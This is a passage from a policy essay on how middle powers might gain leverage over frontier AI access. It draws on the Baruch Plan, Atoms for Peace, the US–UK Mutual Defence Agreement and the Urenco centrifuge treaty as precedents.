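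Leicht agrees that chokepoints are normally of limited use, but sees one promising case, which he calls a "coercion shield". A coalition building its own frontier model could threaten to restrict chipmaking machines and materials if the United States stopped selling it chips. The threat would be aimed partly at Nvidia, which would then have a reason to lobby for continued sales. It is more believable than most such threats because the United States would only have to keep selling. Sharing control of an international project would be a far larger demand, so the threat would have to be more painful for both sides.

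### Talent

Claims about which countries have the best researchers depend on how people count them. The post on the OECD's site says that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. Suri's article in the Hindustan Times says, without giving a source, that the two superpowers control nearly 70% of top-tier researchers. Both could be true, since a Canadian working in California would count toward both totals.

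A government can try to recruit researchers who could return home for a joint project, but it can't withhold people who are free to leave. Leicht describes hiring from the leading laboratories as a mostly legal form of industrial espionage, because employees bring methods with them. He expects this to become less effective as laboratories divide up their secrets and rely more on AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own. He expects agents to make up most of the workforce at a frontier developer by 2027. Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for building rival ones, so a country without access to those models would be short of labour as well as software.

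### Energy and sites

AI data centres need large amounts of power quickly, and many middle powers can provide it. Leicht lists renewable energy in Australia, Scandinavia and Iberia, nuclear power in France and Finland, and former industrial areas in Germany with strong grid connections. Because developers can choose among so many countries, a single host has little leverage. The host gains leverage once the centre is running, but closing it would cost the host revenue and discourage later investors.

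The Gulf states show the limits of this asset. Chatham House argues that the United Arab Emirates' investments help reinforce US dominance, and that junior partners have few options if the superpower's priorities change. Sites also need protection. Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the Emirates and Bahrain during the war that began in February 2026.

### Markets

A large market can change how foreign companies behave, as the European Union's has done with American technology firms. A market gives the most leverage where buyers care about more than price. Brookings suggests hospitals, electricity grids, railways and ports as examples, where regulators may reject a Chinese system however cheap it is. Governments could agree to buy from one another's suppliers, which would give those suppliers steady revenue and the operating data they need to improve.

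Under Leicht's plan, governments would push their own industries to use the joint project's models, and he concedes that this would be disastrous if the models were poor. Europe would also have to act as one buyer, but its governments still compete over which country will host the computing centres and whose company will lead.

### Testing expertise

A government needs skilled people to judge whether a model is dangerous, and companies have a reason to work with these testers, who may find faults before attackers do. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. This did not protect Britain on 12 June, because the order made no exception for British nationals.

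The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had a stronger position because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls. It tested the old and new safeguards while Anthropic was negotiating to have the controls lifted, and by Anthropic's account it found them extremely strong. Other countries can train testers, but they can't as easily gain power over the developer. Withholding expertise is also awkward, because a government that keeps quiet about a dangerous flaw leaves its own citizens exposed to it.

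### Four possible worlds

The value of all these assets depends on how the technology develops. The Carnegie paper reduces this to how fast the frontier advances and how large the "frontier premium" is, meaning the gap between the best systems and the cheap or open alternatives. Combining these two variables gives four possible worlds.

Fast progress with a large gap produces "Chokepoint World". A few developers pull ahead by using enormous computing power, and they learn to stop rivals from training cheaper models on their outputs. The United States keeps its lead in chips and has the means and motive to restrict its best systems. Winter-Levy and colleagues think a middle power's best bet may then be to hold a place in the supply chain that makes the United States reluctant to cut it off. In this world, the leader has the most to offer partners and the least need for them.

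The other three worlds are called Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage. The remaining combinations' implications for leverage follow from the variables. If the gap is large but progress is slow, access is still worth paying for and negotiators have time to write and test an agreement. Followers also have a realistic chance of catching up, so a threat to build is more credible. This combination probably suits the strategy best of the four.

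If progress is fast and the gap is small, many states soon have powerful models, so withholding one achieves little. Dangerous capabilities spread too, so methods for testing and securing models become more valuable than the models. If progress is slow and the gap is small, the advantage goes to countries that use AI well, and a joint project would have to attract members with its funding or science.

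The Carnegie paper notes that the variables aren't fully independent, because reliance on huge computing capacity may produce both rapid progress and a large gap. The evidence from June is mixed, since the American government was willing to restrict access, as in Chokepoint World, but the gap seems to have been small on the task that worried it. Given this uncertainty, Carnegie looks for strategies that work in several worlds, and chokepoints are its leading candidate.

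### Build, pool or specialise

Leicht predicted on 13 May that access to frontier AI would soon be scarce and selective. His plan for that future is for the European Union, Canada and Australia to found a public-private laboratory that would try to match the American frontier. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they depend on the United States for security. His $500 billion estimate breaks down as follows.

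| Item in Leicht's plan | Cost, $ billion |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 |
| Temporary computing capacity | 25 |
| Energy and grid improvements | 13 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Use of foreign AI agents | 3 |
| Payments to keep voters and industries on side | 80 |
| Total | 486–511 |

The largest item, computing capacity, would pay for about three million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, which need 5 to 6 gigawatts of power. Leicht claims only to have the right order of magnitude, and some of his figures are inconsistent. For example, he allows $10 billion for 150 senior researchers on $5–8 million a year, who would cost $3–5 billion over four years. Errors of that size don't change the conclusion, because computing capacity accounts for more than 60% of the total.

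Leicht rejects the cheaper course of staying a few months behind the frontier. He argues that if the United States cuts off access to its best models, followers can no longer study or copy them, and second-best systems won't meet the need. If access stays open, importing models is cheaper than building them. This leaves out the case in which access is merely unreliable and an adequate fallback would be worth having. Leicht grants that followers weaken the American developers' leverage a little and are useful where frontier models aren't needed.

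He has more serious reservations about the full plan. The United States could lure members away with data centres and exemptions from export controls, and voters might tire of paying. The coalition would also use most of its chokepoint leverage to secure chips, leaving little for other goals, including safety rules. He expects no government to attempt the plan and still prefers access deals with the United States.

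Advocates of pooling use much lower figures. The post on the OECD's site puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, rising to several billion within a few years. Training costs the same however many people use the result, so countries can share the cost and then run their own copies. Leicht warns that the cost of a final training run is misleading, because a developer also pays for experiments, staff and the agents that do its research. The lower figures are reasonable for training a single model, but his are closer to the cost of staying at the frontier.

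The European Council on Foreign Relations proposes a club in which other middle powers would help pay for Europe's gigafactories and open their own computing centres in exchange. The club would also back new methods that might make frontier AI cheaper. It would begin with development and leave regulation for later, because most middle powers currently care more about innovation. That might make the club easier to found, but members would build capability together before agreeing on any safety limits.

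Canada and Germany have formed a smaller partnership, the Sovereign Technology Alliance, but it has not brought either country close to the frontier. Leicht lists Canada's Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha among the companies that have failed to get anywhere near parity, and would absorb their staff but not keep their structures.

Brookings proposes concentrating on industrial AI, where Europe, Japan and South Korea have factories, robotics companies and operating data. It would avoid competing with China on price, since China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. The plan would still be expensive, though it sounds more modest than Leicht's. Brookings estimates that a credible effort would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while existing European and national instruments could plausibly supply tens of billions. A half-finished industrial programme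 would still leave its members with useful systems, whereas Leicht considers a frontier laboratory that misses the frontier not worth having.

Even a modest coalition might meet American resistance. Japan, South Korea and the European Union all belong to Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing AI supply chains. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter telling members that they could not also join "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter. Its immediate target was a new Chinese-led AI organisation, but the draft didn't mention China, and its wording was broad enough to cover a joint laboratory of American allies.

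## The American nuclear monopoly and the plan to share it

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and its government offered to place the technology behind them under an international body. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) describe this as a rare moment when influential people in a state with a technological monopoly seriously considered giving it up. They warn that it is a single case and that one large shock could have changed the outcome. What the participants knew and did at each step is therefore better evidence than the plan's failure.

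In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. To prepare the American position, the State Department formed a committee under Dean Acheson, its second-ranking official, which handed the work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power agency, chaired the group. It included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb. In seven weeks they produced the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which Hammond later used as a precedent for AI.

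The consultants expected other countries to catch up within five to twenty years whatever the United States did. Sharing the technology would only end the monopoly sooner, so the offer was less generous than it sounds.

### Why inspection alone would fail

In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously rejected the obvious plan they began with, in which nations would promise not to make bombs and inspectors would check that they kept the promise. Peaceful atomic energy and bomb-making use the same materials and plants for most of the production process, so an inspector at a lawful plant would have to work out what its owners intended to do with the product.

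Guarding against diversion at a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium, would also take an estimated 300 inspectors. They would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of scientists, probably including students. The consultants doubted that able people would want such a job. Inspectors who did no research of their own would soon fall behind, and they could hardly search for a factory that used a process they didn't know about.

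Rivalry lay behind these practical problems. As long as nations ran their own plants and competed for uranium, each would suspect the others of cheating, and that suspicion would give it a reason to start a secret programme.

The consultants proposed changing what counted as a violation. If only an international body were allowed to mine uranium, any other mine would be illegal, whatever its owners intended. Inspectors would look for prohibited activities, which is much easier than judging the purpose of lawful ones.

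### What the Authority would own and run

The proposed Atomic Development Authority would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium. It would run the mines, refineries, uranium enrichment plants and plutonium production reactors, including the American facilities at Oak Ridge and Hanford. It alone would be allowed to research atomic explosives, so that nobody else could discover a new kind of bomb first.

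Nations and companies would keep the safer activities, such as using radioactive tracers in medicine, running small research reactors and eventually building power stations. The Authority would lease them "denatured" fuel, altered to make it unsuitable for bombs. The consultants expected about half of all atomic power to come from the Authority's own plants, as a by-product, and the other half to be open to competition.

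Denatured fuel was a weak point of the plan. The consultants conceded that a skilled state could reverse the process, and estimated that it would need two or three years to turn the fuel from one power reactor into a few bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the kind of denaturing the plan required isn't technically possible, although people believed in it at the time. The public questioned denaturing so quickly that General Leslie Groves, the head of the wartime bomb project, called his leading scientists together to respond, according to a Department of State press release of 9 April, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946).

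The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among countries to keep a "strategic balance". It could not defend a plant against its host country, and United Nations guards would be little more than a token. But a country that seized the plants on its territory would gain no lasting advantage, because other countries would have similar plants on theirs. The plan would have shared power fully, since partners would end up with the physical means of making bombs.

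The handover would happen in stages, with the design of the bomb coming last. Acheson's committee estimated that the facts needed for the first discussions might save a well-equipped country up to a year of a five-year bomb programme. The plan required the United States to stop making bombs at some stage but didn't say when. The consultants left the order of steps to negotiators because they thought it would affect whether nations accepted the plan but not whether the plan worked.

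### Baruch's changes and the order of steps

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. The consultants had left out penalties because they didn't want to imply mistrust of the Soviet Union. According to OSTI's *international control*, part of a US Energy Department history, Baruch's one major change was to demand "immediate and certain" punishment that no country could veto in the Security Council. Zaidi and Dafoe report that he also moved mining and refining towards private industry and insisted on a survey of Soviet resources as a first step.

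Much of the public argument was about the veto, although it probably mattered little. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to act against it, even by going to war, whatever the Security Council decided. The Soviet government still had a reason to care about the veto, which was its main protection in a Council dominated by the United States and its allies.

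The order of steps was a more serious obstacle. Wallace compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards: the Americans didn't know how far Soviet research had progressed or how much uranium and thorium the country had. Baruch's sequence required the Soviet Union to reveal both at the start, while the United States kept its bombs, factories and long-range bombers. The Americans could then decide whether to continue. They would also have learned from a survey where to aim if they ever attacked the Soviet programme.

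This imbalance predated Baruch. The consultants had also wanted the Authority to begin with raw materials, because none of its other controls would work without control of these. The American government had reason to worry about giving up the bomb first, since its reduced army could not have defended Europe against a Soviet invasion and it was counting on the bomb to deter one. Because only one side had the bomb, any sequence of steps would have left one side exposed. This sequence exposed the Soviet Union, which could not take back what a survey had revealed, while the United States could keep its bombs until the end.

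### The Soviet counter-proposal and the vote

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on 19 June 1946, five days after Baruch's speech. He proposed a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and require existing ones to be destroyed within three months of its taking effect. One United Nations committee would organise the exchange of scientific information and another would monitor compliance. The Security Council veto would remain.

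| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plants | Authority owns and runs them | Authority owns or manages them | No international ownership |
| Early step | Authority takes control of raw materials | Survey of Soviet resources | Destruction of all bombs |
| American bombs | Given up at an unspecified later stage | Kept until controls are working | Destroyed within three months |
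| Penalties | None specified | Certain punishment, no veto | Left to each country's own law |

The Soviet sequence was as one-sided as Baruch's, because only the United States had atomic bombs to destroy. Historians believe the Soviet government proposed it for propaganda and perhaps to learn about the American programme.

Declassified cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, give some support to that view. The historian David Holloway discusses them in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In October a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation complained that its position looked weak because it seemed to oppose any verification. In early November Molotov suggested adding permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin approved two days later. This was formally a concession, but it would have left inspection under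 a body in which the Soviet Union had a veto.

At the end of 1946, ten of the UN commission's twelve members voted for Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan still failed, because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council. The argument about sequence continued for years. The UMD Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* summarises a draft directive from November 1948 in which the Soviet government still saw no use in production quotas unless a ban on atomic weapons came with them.

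### Whether the monopoly was leverage

Stalin probably wanted his own bomb whatever the Americans offered. He launched a crash programme in August 1945, months before anyone in Washington had a detailed plan to share. Gromyko wrote forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman wouldn't either. A recollection that old deserves some caution. The published cables mostly concern tactics, so they can't show how Stalin would have treated a better offer. The date of the crash programme is stronger evidence than either. If this explanation is right, the monopoly made the Soviet Union want its own capability more than a share in someone else's.

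Even a willing partner would have found the American terms hard to accept. Zaidi and Dafoe report that Baruch's team wanted only a deal that required no substantial compromise from the United States. By mid-1946 the administration had lost any hope it had of an agreement and was negotiating partly for propaganda. One reason for this approach was confidence in the American lead. Groves doubted that Soviet industry could copy the bomb or process the country's supposedly poor uranium, and one war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. On this account, the United States might have been able to use its monopoly as leverage, but it never tried because it overestimated how well it would do alone.

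Distrust was also a problem, and it grew with the disputes over Poland, Romania, Germany and Iran and with the discovery of Soviet spies in the atomic programme. Even friendlier governments would have faced part of the problem, because inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have revealed Soviet targets for an attack and opened a closed society to foreigners. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that equal military strength would have made a balanced agreement easier to find, which would mean that the monopoly was an obstacle to agreement.

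Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that there were more than enough causes for the plan to fail. Soviet determination is the best supported of the three explanations, so better terms alone would probably not have saved the plan. None of the three fits the idea that possessing the bomb swayed the Soviet government, the only one whose consent mattered. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, had expected the bomb to strengthen his bargaining position with the Soviets, but turned to cooperation when he saw during the 1945 talks that it didn't. The monopoly may have helped win the votes of other governments, but most of them had no atomic programme to give up.

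Some Americans wanted to use the monopoly as a threat. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum threatening to bomb Soviet atomic facilities unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. The threat would have been hard to believe because air strikes would probably have started a general war in which Soviet forces overran much of Europe. The American public was also tired of fighting, and the United States had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947.

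### Atoms for Peace and the founding of the IAEA

By the time President Eisenhower gave his Atoms for Peace speech to the UN General Assembly in December 1953, the monopoly was over. Britain had tested a bomb too, after the McMahon Act of 1946 cut it off from American atomic secrets. Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers contribute uranium and other fissile materials to an international agency, which would use them for power, medicine and agriculture.

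The United States then offered other countries research reactors, enriched uranium to fuel them and training for their scientists, mostly through bilateral agreements. In return, recipients promised to use the help for peaceful purposes and accepted safeguards, the measurements and inspections that check that nobody diverts material to weapons. The Authority would have shared power over nuclear technology, but these agreements shared only its benefits. Recipients gained no say over American weapons, and the United States kept all its plants.

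The Soviet government was sceptical at first, and in 1954 it objected, correctly, that reactors built for electricity also produce material for bombs. It eventually joined the negotiations to keep the United States from dominating civil nuclear energy worldwide, and to gain political influence and scientific contacts. Twelve governments drafted the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency in Washington between February and April 1956, and the agency opened the following year. India and other developing countries opposed strict safeguards, with Soviet support.

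The new agency was easier to agree on because it required much less of countries than the Authority would have. The nuclear powers kept their bombs, and their military plants stayed closed to inspectors. The Soviet Union already had weapons and no longer had to choose between joining and building. The exchange also avoided the problem of who goes first, since a country could receive a reactor and accept checks on it under the same agreement.

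It is fair to say the agency succeeded where the Authority failed, but it had an easier task. The Authority was meant to prevent a nuclear arms race. The American and Soviet arsenals grew to more than 10,000 warheads by 1959, and the agency's statute gave it no power to stop them. Inspection of all nuclear material in countries without the bomb came only with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The agency's inspectors have relied heavily on measuring methods from national laboratories.

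Backovsky and Bryson give a more generous account in *Going Nuclear?*. They consider the agency one of the most effective international organisations, and attribute this to American leadership combined with an institution that other countries regarded as legitimate. Its staff have some independence from governments and combine technical with political work. In 2003 its director general told the Security Council that inspectors had found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, contradicting the United States. Such independence helps an agency persuade other countries, but is less attractive to a leading country that wants to keep control.

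Atoms for Peace is better evidence for leverage than the Baruch Plan, though still limited. Without a monopoly, the United States obtained inspection rights from countries that wanted reactors and could not soon build them alone. It gained no comparable concession from the Soviet Union. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post, draws the lesson for AI that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. The history supports that claim, but partial measures left most of the nuclear danger in place.

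### Whether the programme spread the bomb

Critics of Atoms for Peace argue that it gave countries knowledge and equipment they could use for weapons. People learn to handle nuclear fuel by running a research reactor, and some types of reactor produce plutonium in amounts useful for weapons. India is the standard example. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply a research reactor, and the United States sold India the heavy water to run it. India promised to use both peacefully but did not accept international inspection. It used plutonium from this reactor in its first nuclear test in 1974, which it described as a peaceful explosion.

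Defenders of the programme reply that other countries would have supplied the technology instead. The Soviet Union was helping China with nuclear technology in the same decade, and Britain, Canada and France could all export reactors. By refusing, the United States would have given up the chance to inspect and done little to stop the spread of knowledge. Most of the countries that received help never built a bomb.

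The reply is convincing about the general policy by the mid-1950s, when suppliers really were competing, but it doesn't excuse the Indian arrangement. The suppliers delivered before any inspection system was in place, and afterwards they had little left to withhold. A state that shares AI capability in return for safety commitments could make the same mistake.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks

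The 1946 plan depended on the fact that a bomb programme had to start with uranium, which occurs in rich deposits in relatively few places. The consultants admitted that control would be vastly more difficult if atomic energy could come from clay or iron. The closest equivalent to uranium in AI is the advanced chip. Backovsky and Bryson argue that AI is more physical than people assume, because computation needs energy, space and chips, and that American controls on chip technology already resemble those on nuclear equipment. But chips are a looser constraint, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from fewer of them, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes much less. Most advanced chips also do ordinary commercial work, so finding them in a building does not indicate a violation.

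The difference is larger because model weights can be copied. Diverting plutonium leaves the owner with less of it, so careful accounting may reveal the loss, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. The Authority could also have kept some control over the power stations it supplied because they would have needed more fuel, whereas a model does not run out. The nearest equivalent of the fuel lease is access to a model that stays in the leader's own data centres. Sharing the weights would make a strategic balance easy to achieve, since every member could have a copy, but the members could not undo even one leak.

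Safeguards also rely on measurement. Inspectors can weigh uranium and test its enrichment, but AI capability has no comparable measure, and computing thresholds are only a rough guide to it. Even the experts of 1946 were wrong about denatured fuel, and an AI authority would have to separate safe models from dangerous ones with much poorer measurements. Zaidi and Dafoe add that the risk of accidents is harder to understand with AI than with nuclear weapons, and probably harder to manage. Once a country can reliably retaliate after a nuclear attack, more bombs add little to its security, but nobody has found an obvious level at which more AI capability stops being useful.

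Private ownership would complicate any American offer. In 1946 the government owned the bombs and the plants, and a civilian nuclear industry barely existed, whereas today's leading AI models belong to private companies. Transferring a company's best systems to an international body would go much further than the June 2026 order, which interrupted access to them. A transfer would probably require legislation and compensation, and the company's shareholders and customers would have reasons to fight it.

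Zaidi and Dafoe also wrote in 2021 that AI research was more public and international than the bomb project had been. That difference has narrowed, since the leading developers now guard their weights and many of their methods. The two cases still differ in how visible the danger is. Governments had seen two cities destroyed before the talks of 1946 began, and even then most American policymakers did not worry enough about an arms race to accept an agreement that required major concessions. A government that proposed to share control of AI would have to make its case before AI had caused any harm on that scale.

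## Britain's bomb and the European centrifuge

In August 1946, while the United Nations was still discussing the Baruch Plan, the United States cut Britain off from the atomic research the two countries had done together during the war. Britain then built its own bomb, and in 1958 it gained access to American weapon designs. In 1970 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to merge their separate uranium enrichment programmes into one enterprise, Urenco. In both cases weaker states developed a technology at home before they gained a place in a partnership. A follower in AI would also have to develop the technology first, but the order of events in these cases doesn't prove that the technology earned those states their place.

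### From partner to outsider

Britain entered the atomic partnership with an early lead in theory. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, wrote a six-page memorandum on how an atomic weapon could work. Lee (2022), in *Crucial?*, credits the memorandum with allowing British scientists to deal with the Americans as equals.

The balance had shifted toward the United States by 19 August 1943, when Churchill and Roosevelt signed the Quebec Agreement. They pooled the two countries' work and promised never to use the weapon against each other, or against anyone else without each other's consent. According to Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), building large plants on both sides of the Atlantic would have wasted wartime resources, so the United States carried a far greater share of the expense. The plants and most of the experience of running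 them were therefore in America.

A year later the two leaders agreed that full military and commercial collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments chose to end it. They also rejected telling the world about the project as a step toward international control, as Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill ”Tube Alloys” Deal* (1944) records.

These promises did not bind Congress, where few members knew of them. After the war President Truman needed a law to move the atomic programme from the army to a civilian commission. Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* describes a range of American opinion, from people who thought their country alone had the secret of the bomb to people who saw only technical and industrial barriers to building one. The resulting McMahon Act of 1946 made nuclear collaboration with other countries illegal, "on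 pain of imprisonment or even death", in the words of the historian John Baylis. Britain had contributed to the joint project but lost access to the results because it had relied on promises from a president who could not commit Congress.

The damage became harder to repair in 1950, when Klaus Fuchs, a physicist from the British team at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, confessed to passing atomic secrets to the Soviet Union.

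Britain decided to build a bomb alone. Christopher Hinton, one of its nuclear engineers, thought that exclusion from the American programme would make the British think for themselves. Britain exploded its first atomic bomb on 3 October 1952 in the Monte Bello Islands, off Australia. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *British Nuclear Program* (2017) describes the bomb as both an offshoot of the American programme and an independent project. Some British scientists had already helped to build the American bomb, so Britain is weak evidence that a follower can catch up from nothing.

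### Did the hydrogen bomb win cooperation back?

Britain's atomic bomb of 1952 did not reopen the American weapons laboratories to British scientists. The hydrogen bomb is usually credited with doing so, though the dates only partly support this. In the usual account, Britain tested a hydrogen bomb, the Americans recognised Britain as an equal, and the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement a few months later.

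| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 1956 | American financial pressure helps force Britain to halt its attack on Egypt over the Suez Canal |
| May–June 1957 | Britain explodes three large devices in the Pacific and presents them as hydrogen bomb tests |
| 4 October 1957 | The Soviet Union launches Sputnik, the first artificial satellite |
| 25 October 1957 | President Eisenhower promises the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, to ask Congress to change the McMahon Act |
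| 8 November 1957 | Britain explodes its first true hydrogen bomb, on most accounts |
| July 1958 | Congress changes the law and the two governments sign the agreement |

Eisenhower made his promise two weeks before the test that most accounts treat as the first success. The physicist Norman Dombey and the historian Eric Grove date the success even later. They argued in *Britain's Thermonuclear Bluff* (London Review of Books, 1992) that none of the four tests in 1957 was a hydrogen bomb test in the modern sense, and that the series had as much to do with public relations as with physics. On either account, a proven hydrogen bomb cannot explain the promise.

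According to The Independent, Dombey and Grove's research suggested that only top nuclear scientists and an inner circle of the government knew about the bluff. If American officials believed the British announcements of May and June, the bluff could have worked on them too, but the research, as these two publications present it, does not show that it did.

The agreement also had other causes in the same months. Sputnik showed that the Soviet Union had rockets powerful enough to reach American cities, which made allied scientists and bases more valuable. The United States was already preparing to station Thor missiles in eastern England because they could not reach the Soviet Union from America. Macmillan, who had replaced the prime minister responsible for Suez, was working to restore relations with Washington. *Sharing Nuclear Secrets*, a 2023 history by Baylis and Anthony Eames, places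 the agreement within a longer diplomatic recovery by titling its chapter on 1956–58 "Re-building Nuclear Trust".

Britain also had support in Washington, where Eisenhower considered the McMahon Act a mistake. British officials told Baylis that significant numbers of American nuclear scientists, defence and intelligence officials and politicians agreed, and worked with the British to get it repealed. Their account, given in confidential letters, is one-sided and may overrate their own lobbying, but it fits how quickly Eisenhower acted after Sputnik.

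The amended law is the best evidence that British capability mattered. Congress allowed the government to share weapon design information only with an ally that had made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons. Britain met that condition, but Canada, which had also taken part in the wartime project, did not because it had no weapons programme.

American scientists also saw value in British work. The Independent quotes a 1958 report from the US Department of Energy's archives on British developments that "might offer advantages in our weapons systems". The report treats the British as contributors, which is more than diplomacy required. But if the scientists first saw the British work after the July agreement, their opinion would help explain why the exchange lasted, not why it began.

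France tested an atomic bomb in 1960 and a hydrogen bomb in 1968, but never obtained an agreement as broad as Britain's. A weapons programme was nearly a requirement for such an agreement, but it wasn't enough without American trust and a shared strategy. Britain's hydrogen bomb probably improved its terms, while Sputnik and the recovery from Suez better explain the timing of the offer.

### What the two sides exchanged

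Baylis's abstract for *Exchanging Nuclear Secrets* (2001) calls the exchange of vital secrets under the 1958 US–UK Mutual Defence Agreement "unprecedented". The agreement, as quoted in Fandom's wiki article on it, lets the two governments exchange classified information to improve each other's "atomic weapon design, development, and fabrication capability". They can also share defence plans and train each other's personnel. The United States agreed to sell Britain a reactor for a nuclear submarine.

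Amendments in 1959 extended the exchange from information to materials and parts. Britain supplied plutonium and received American material for its military programme in return. When President Bush sought another ten-year extension, he told Congress that these provisions permitted the transfer of nonnuclear parts as well as nuclear materials, according to Butler's *US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement* (2004). By September 2024 the two governments were amending the agreement to keep it in force indefinitely, though *The Shifting Dynamics of UK-US Nuclear Weapons Cooperation* (2024) points to evidence that cooperation has fluctuated since 1958.

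This was power-sharing, since both countries became better at making nuclear weapons. In the bargaining formula, Britain had raised both the value of the joint work and its own outside option, which gave the Americans a reason to want a deal. Britain's capability gained it access to American technology, but the agreement did not limit how many weapons either country could build, and there is no sign that British capability led to any restraint. An AI follower that wanted safety limits would have to ask for something Britain never obtained.

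### The price of cooperation

Britain's own capability weakened once it could borrow from the United States. According to The Independent, its later thermonuclear warheads drew on American designs, although the government claimed Britain had developed them entirely on its own. Borrowing saved money and testing, but each borrowed design left Britain with less experience to rely on if the Americans stopped sharing.

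Britain depended even more on the United States to deliver its warheads. In 1960 it cancelled its own long-range missile, Blue Streak, and decided to buy Skybolt, an American missile designed to be launched from bombers. Two years later the Kennedy administration cancelled Skybolt because of its cost and poor test results, and Britain lost the missile it had planned to rely on. As with the order against Fable 5 in June 2026, the harm to Britain was a side effect of a decision the Americans made for their own reasons.

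Macmillan met Kennedy at Nassau in December 1962 and persuaded him to sell Britain Polaris, a submarine-launched missile. Britain would build the submarines and warheads and assign the force to NATO, except when the British government decided that supreme national interests were at stake. Stoddart's *The 1958 Mutual Defence Agreement and the 1980 Trident Decision* describes the resulting Polaris Sales Agreement of 1963 as an extension of the 1958 arrangements. Britain later replaced Polaris with Trident, another American missile.

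British governments call the force independent because a prime minister can order its use without American permission. Critics reply that a country that gets its missiles from another can hardly be independent. *Mutual Defence Agreement*, by the British nuclear policy research group BASIC, says that the 1958 agreement benefits both countries but also puts an uneven power structure into law. Independence was already in doubt in 1958, when the two governments also concluded the Murphy–Dean agreement on procedures for nuclear retaliation, partly because Parliament was pressing for a promise of consultation. *A matter of joint decision* (2024) treats that agreement as highly significant evidence about Britain's "purported" independence in those years.

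Much of this dispute is about timescale. The United States probably could not stop a British launch tomorrow, but it could make the force unusable over a period of years by withholding missiles, parts and maintenance. A government that runs an American AI model on its own computers would be in a similar position, since it could keep using its copy but would need the supplier for the next model.

### Three centrifuge programmes become one

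Natural uranium contains less than 1% of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and most power stations need a higher share. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas very fast, so the heavier atoms drift outwards and the lighter, more useful ones collect near the centre. Operators pass the gas through many machines in turn. With enough machines or enough time, the same process can produce uranium for bombs.

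Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had worked on centrifuges independently for years. By December 1969 each had reached the point of industrial use, according to their joint statement in Hansard (1969), the record of the British Parliament. The three governments expected nuclear power stations' demand for enriched uranium to grow quickly and wanted a supply in Western Europe. Anthony Wedgwood Benn, Britain's technology minister, told Parliament that centrifuges would be cheaper than the older diffusion method and competitive with the American price.

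Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed the Treaty of Almelo on 4 March 1970, and it came into force in July 1971. Each country, or a company it nominated, had the right to an equal share in the joint enterprises. A company based in Britain would own and run the enrichment plants, and one based in West Germany would design and build them. The first plants were to be at Capenhurst in England and Almelo in the Netherlands. Dividing the companies and plants this way gave each country a visible part of the project.

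Equal ownership did not mean that the partners had contributed equally, and the treaty dealt with that separately. The text is in the UK government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971). The national programmes became contributions to the joint enterprise as follows:

1. Each country licensed its existing patents and know-how to the joint enterprise free of charge.
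2. A group with one member from each country judged how much each programme had contributed to the first joint plant design.
3. The group set a royalty as a percentage of the value of plants built to that design. The enterprise paid it to the three countries in proportion to their contributions, for a fixed period.
4. Rights in inventions from the joint research belonged to the enterprise.

A country with better technology thus received more money, but only for work it had done before the merger, and it got no extra votes. This removed a reason to hold out for a larger share of control. The method could also suit a group of AI laboratories, although their contributions might be harder to value. Engineers could check which programme each feature of a centrifuge plant came from, but an AI training method may be hard to trace once researchers have combined it with others.

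The treaty also made it difficult for members to compete with the enterprise. None could exploit centrifuges commercially outside it. A government that wanted to start a new commercial research programme had to offer it to the enterprise first and wait up to four months for an answer. If the enterprise declined and the government went ahead, the government had to offer it the results before using them. In exchange, the enterprise had to do its best to meet orders from every member country, even if that meant building new plants. A member could leave after ten years with a year's notice, but the secrecy and safeguards provisions would still apply.

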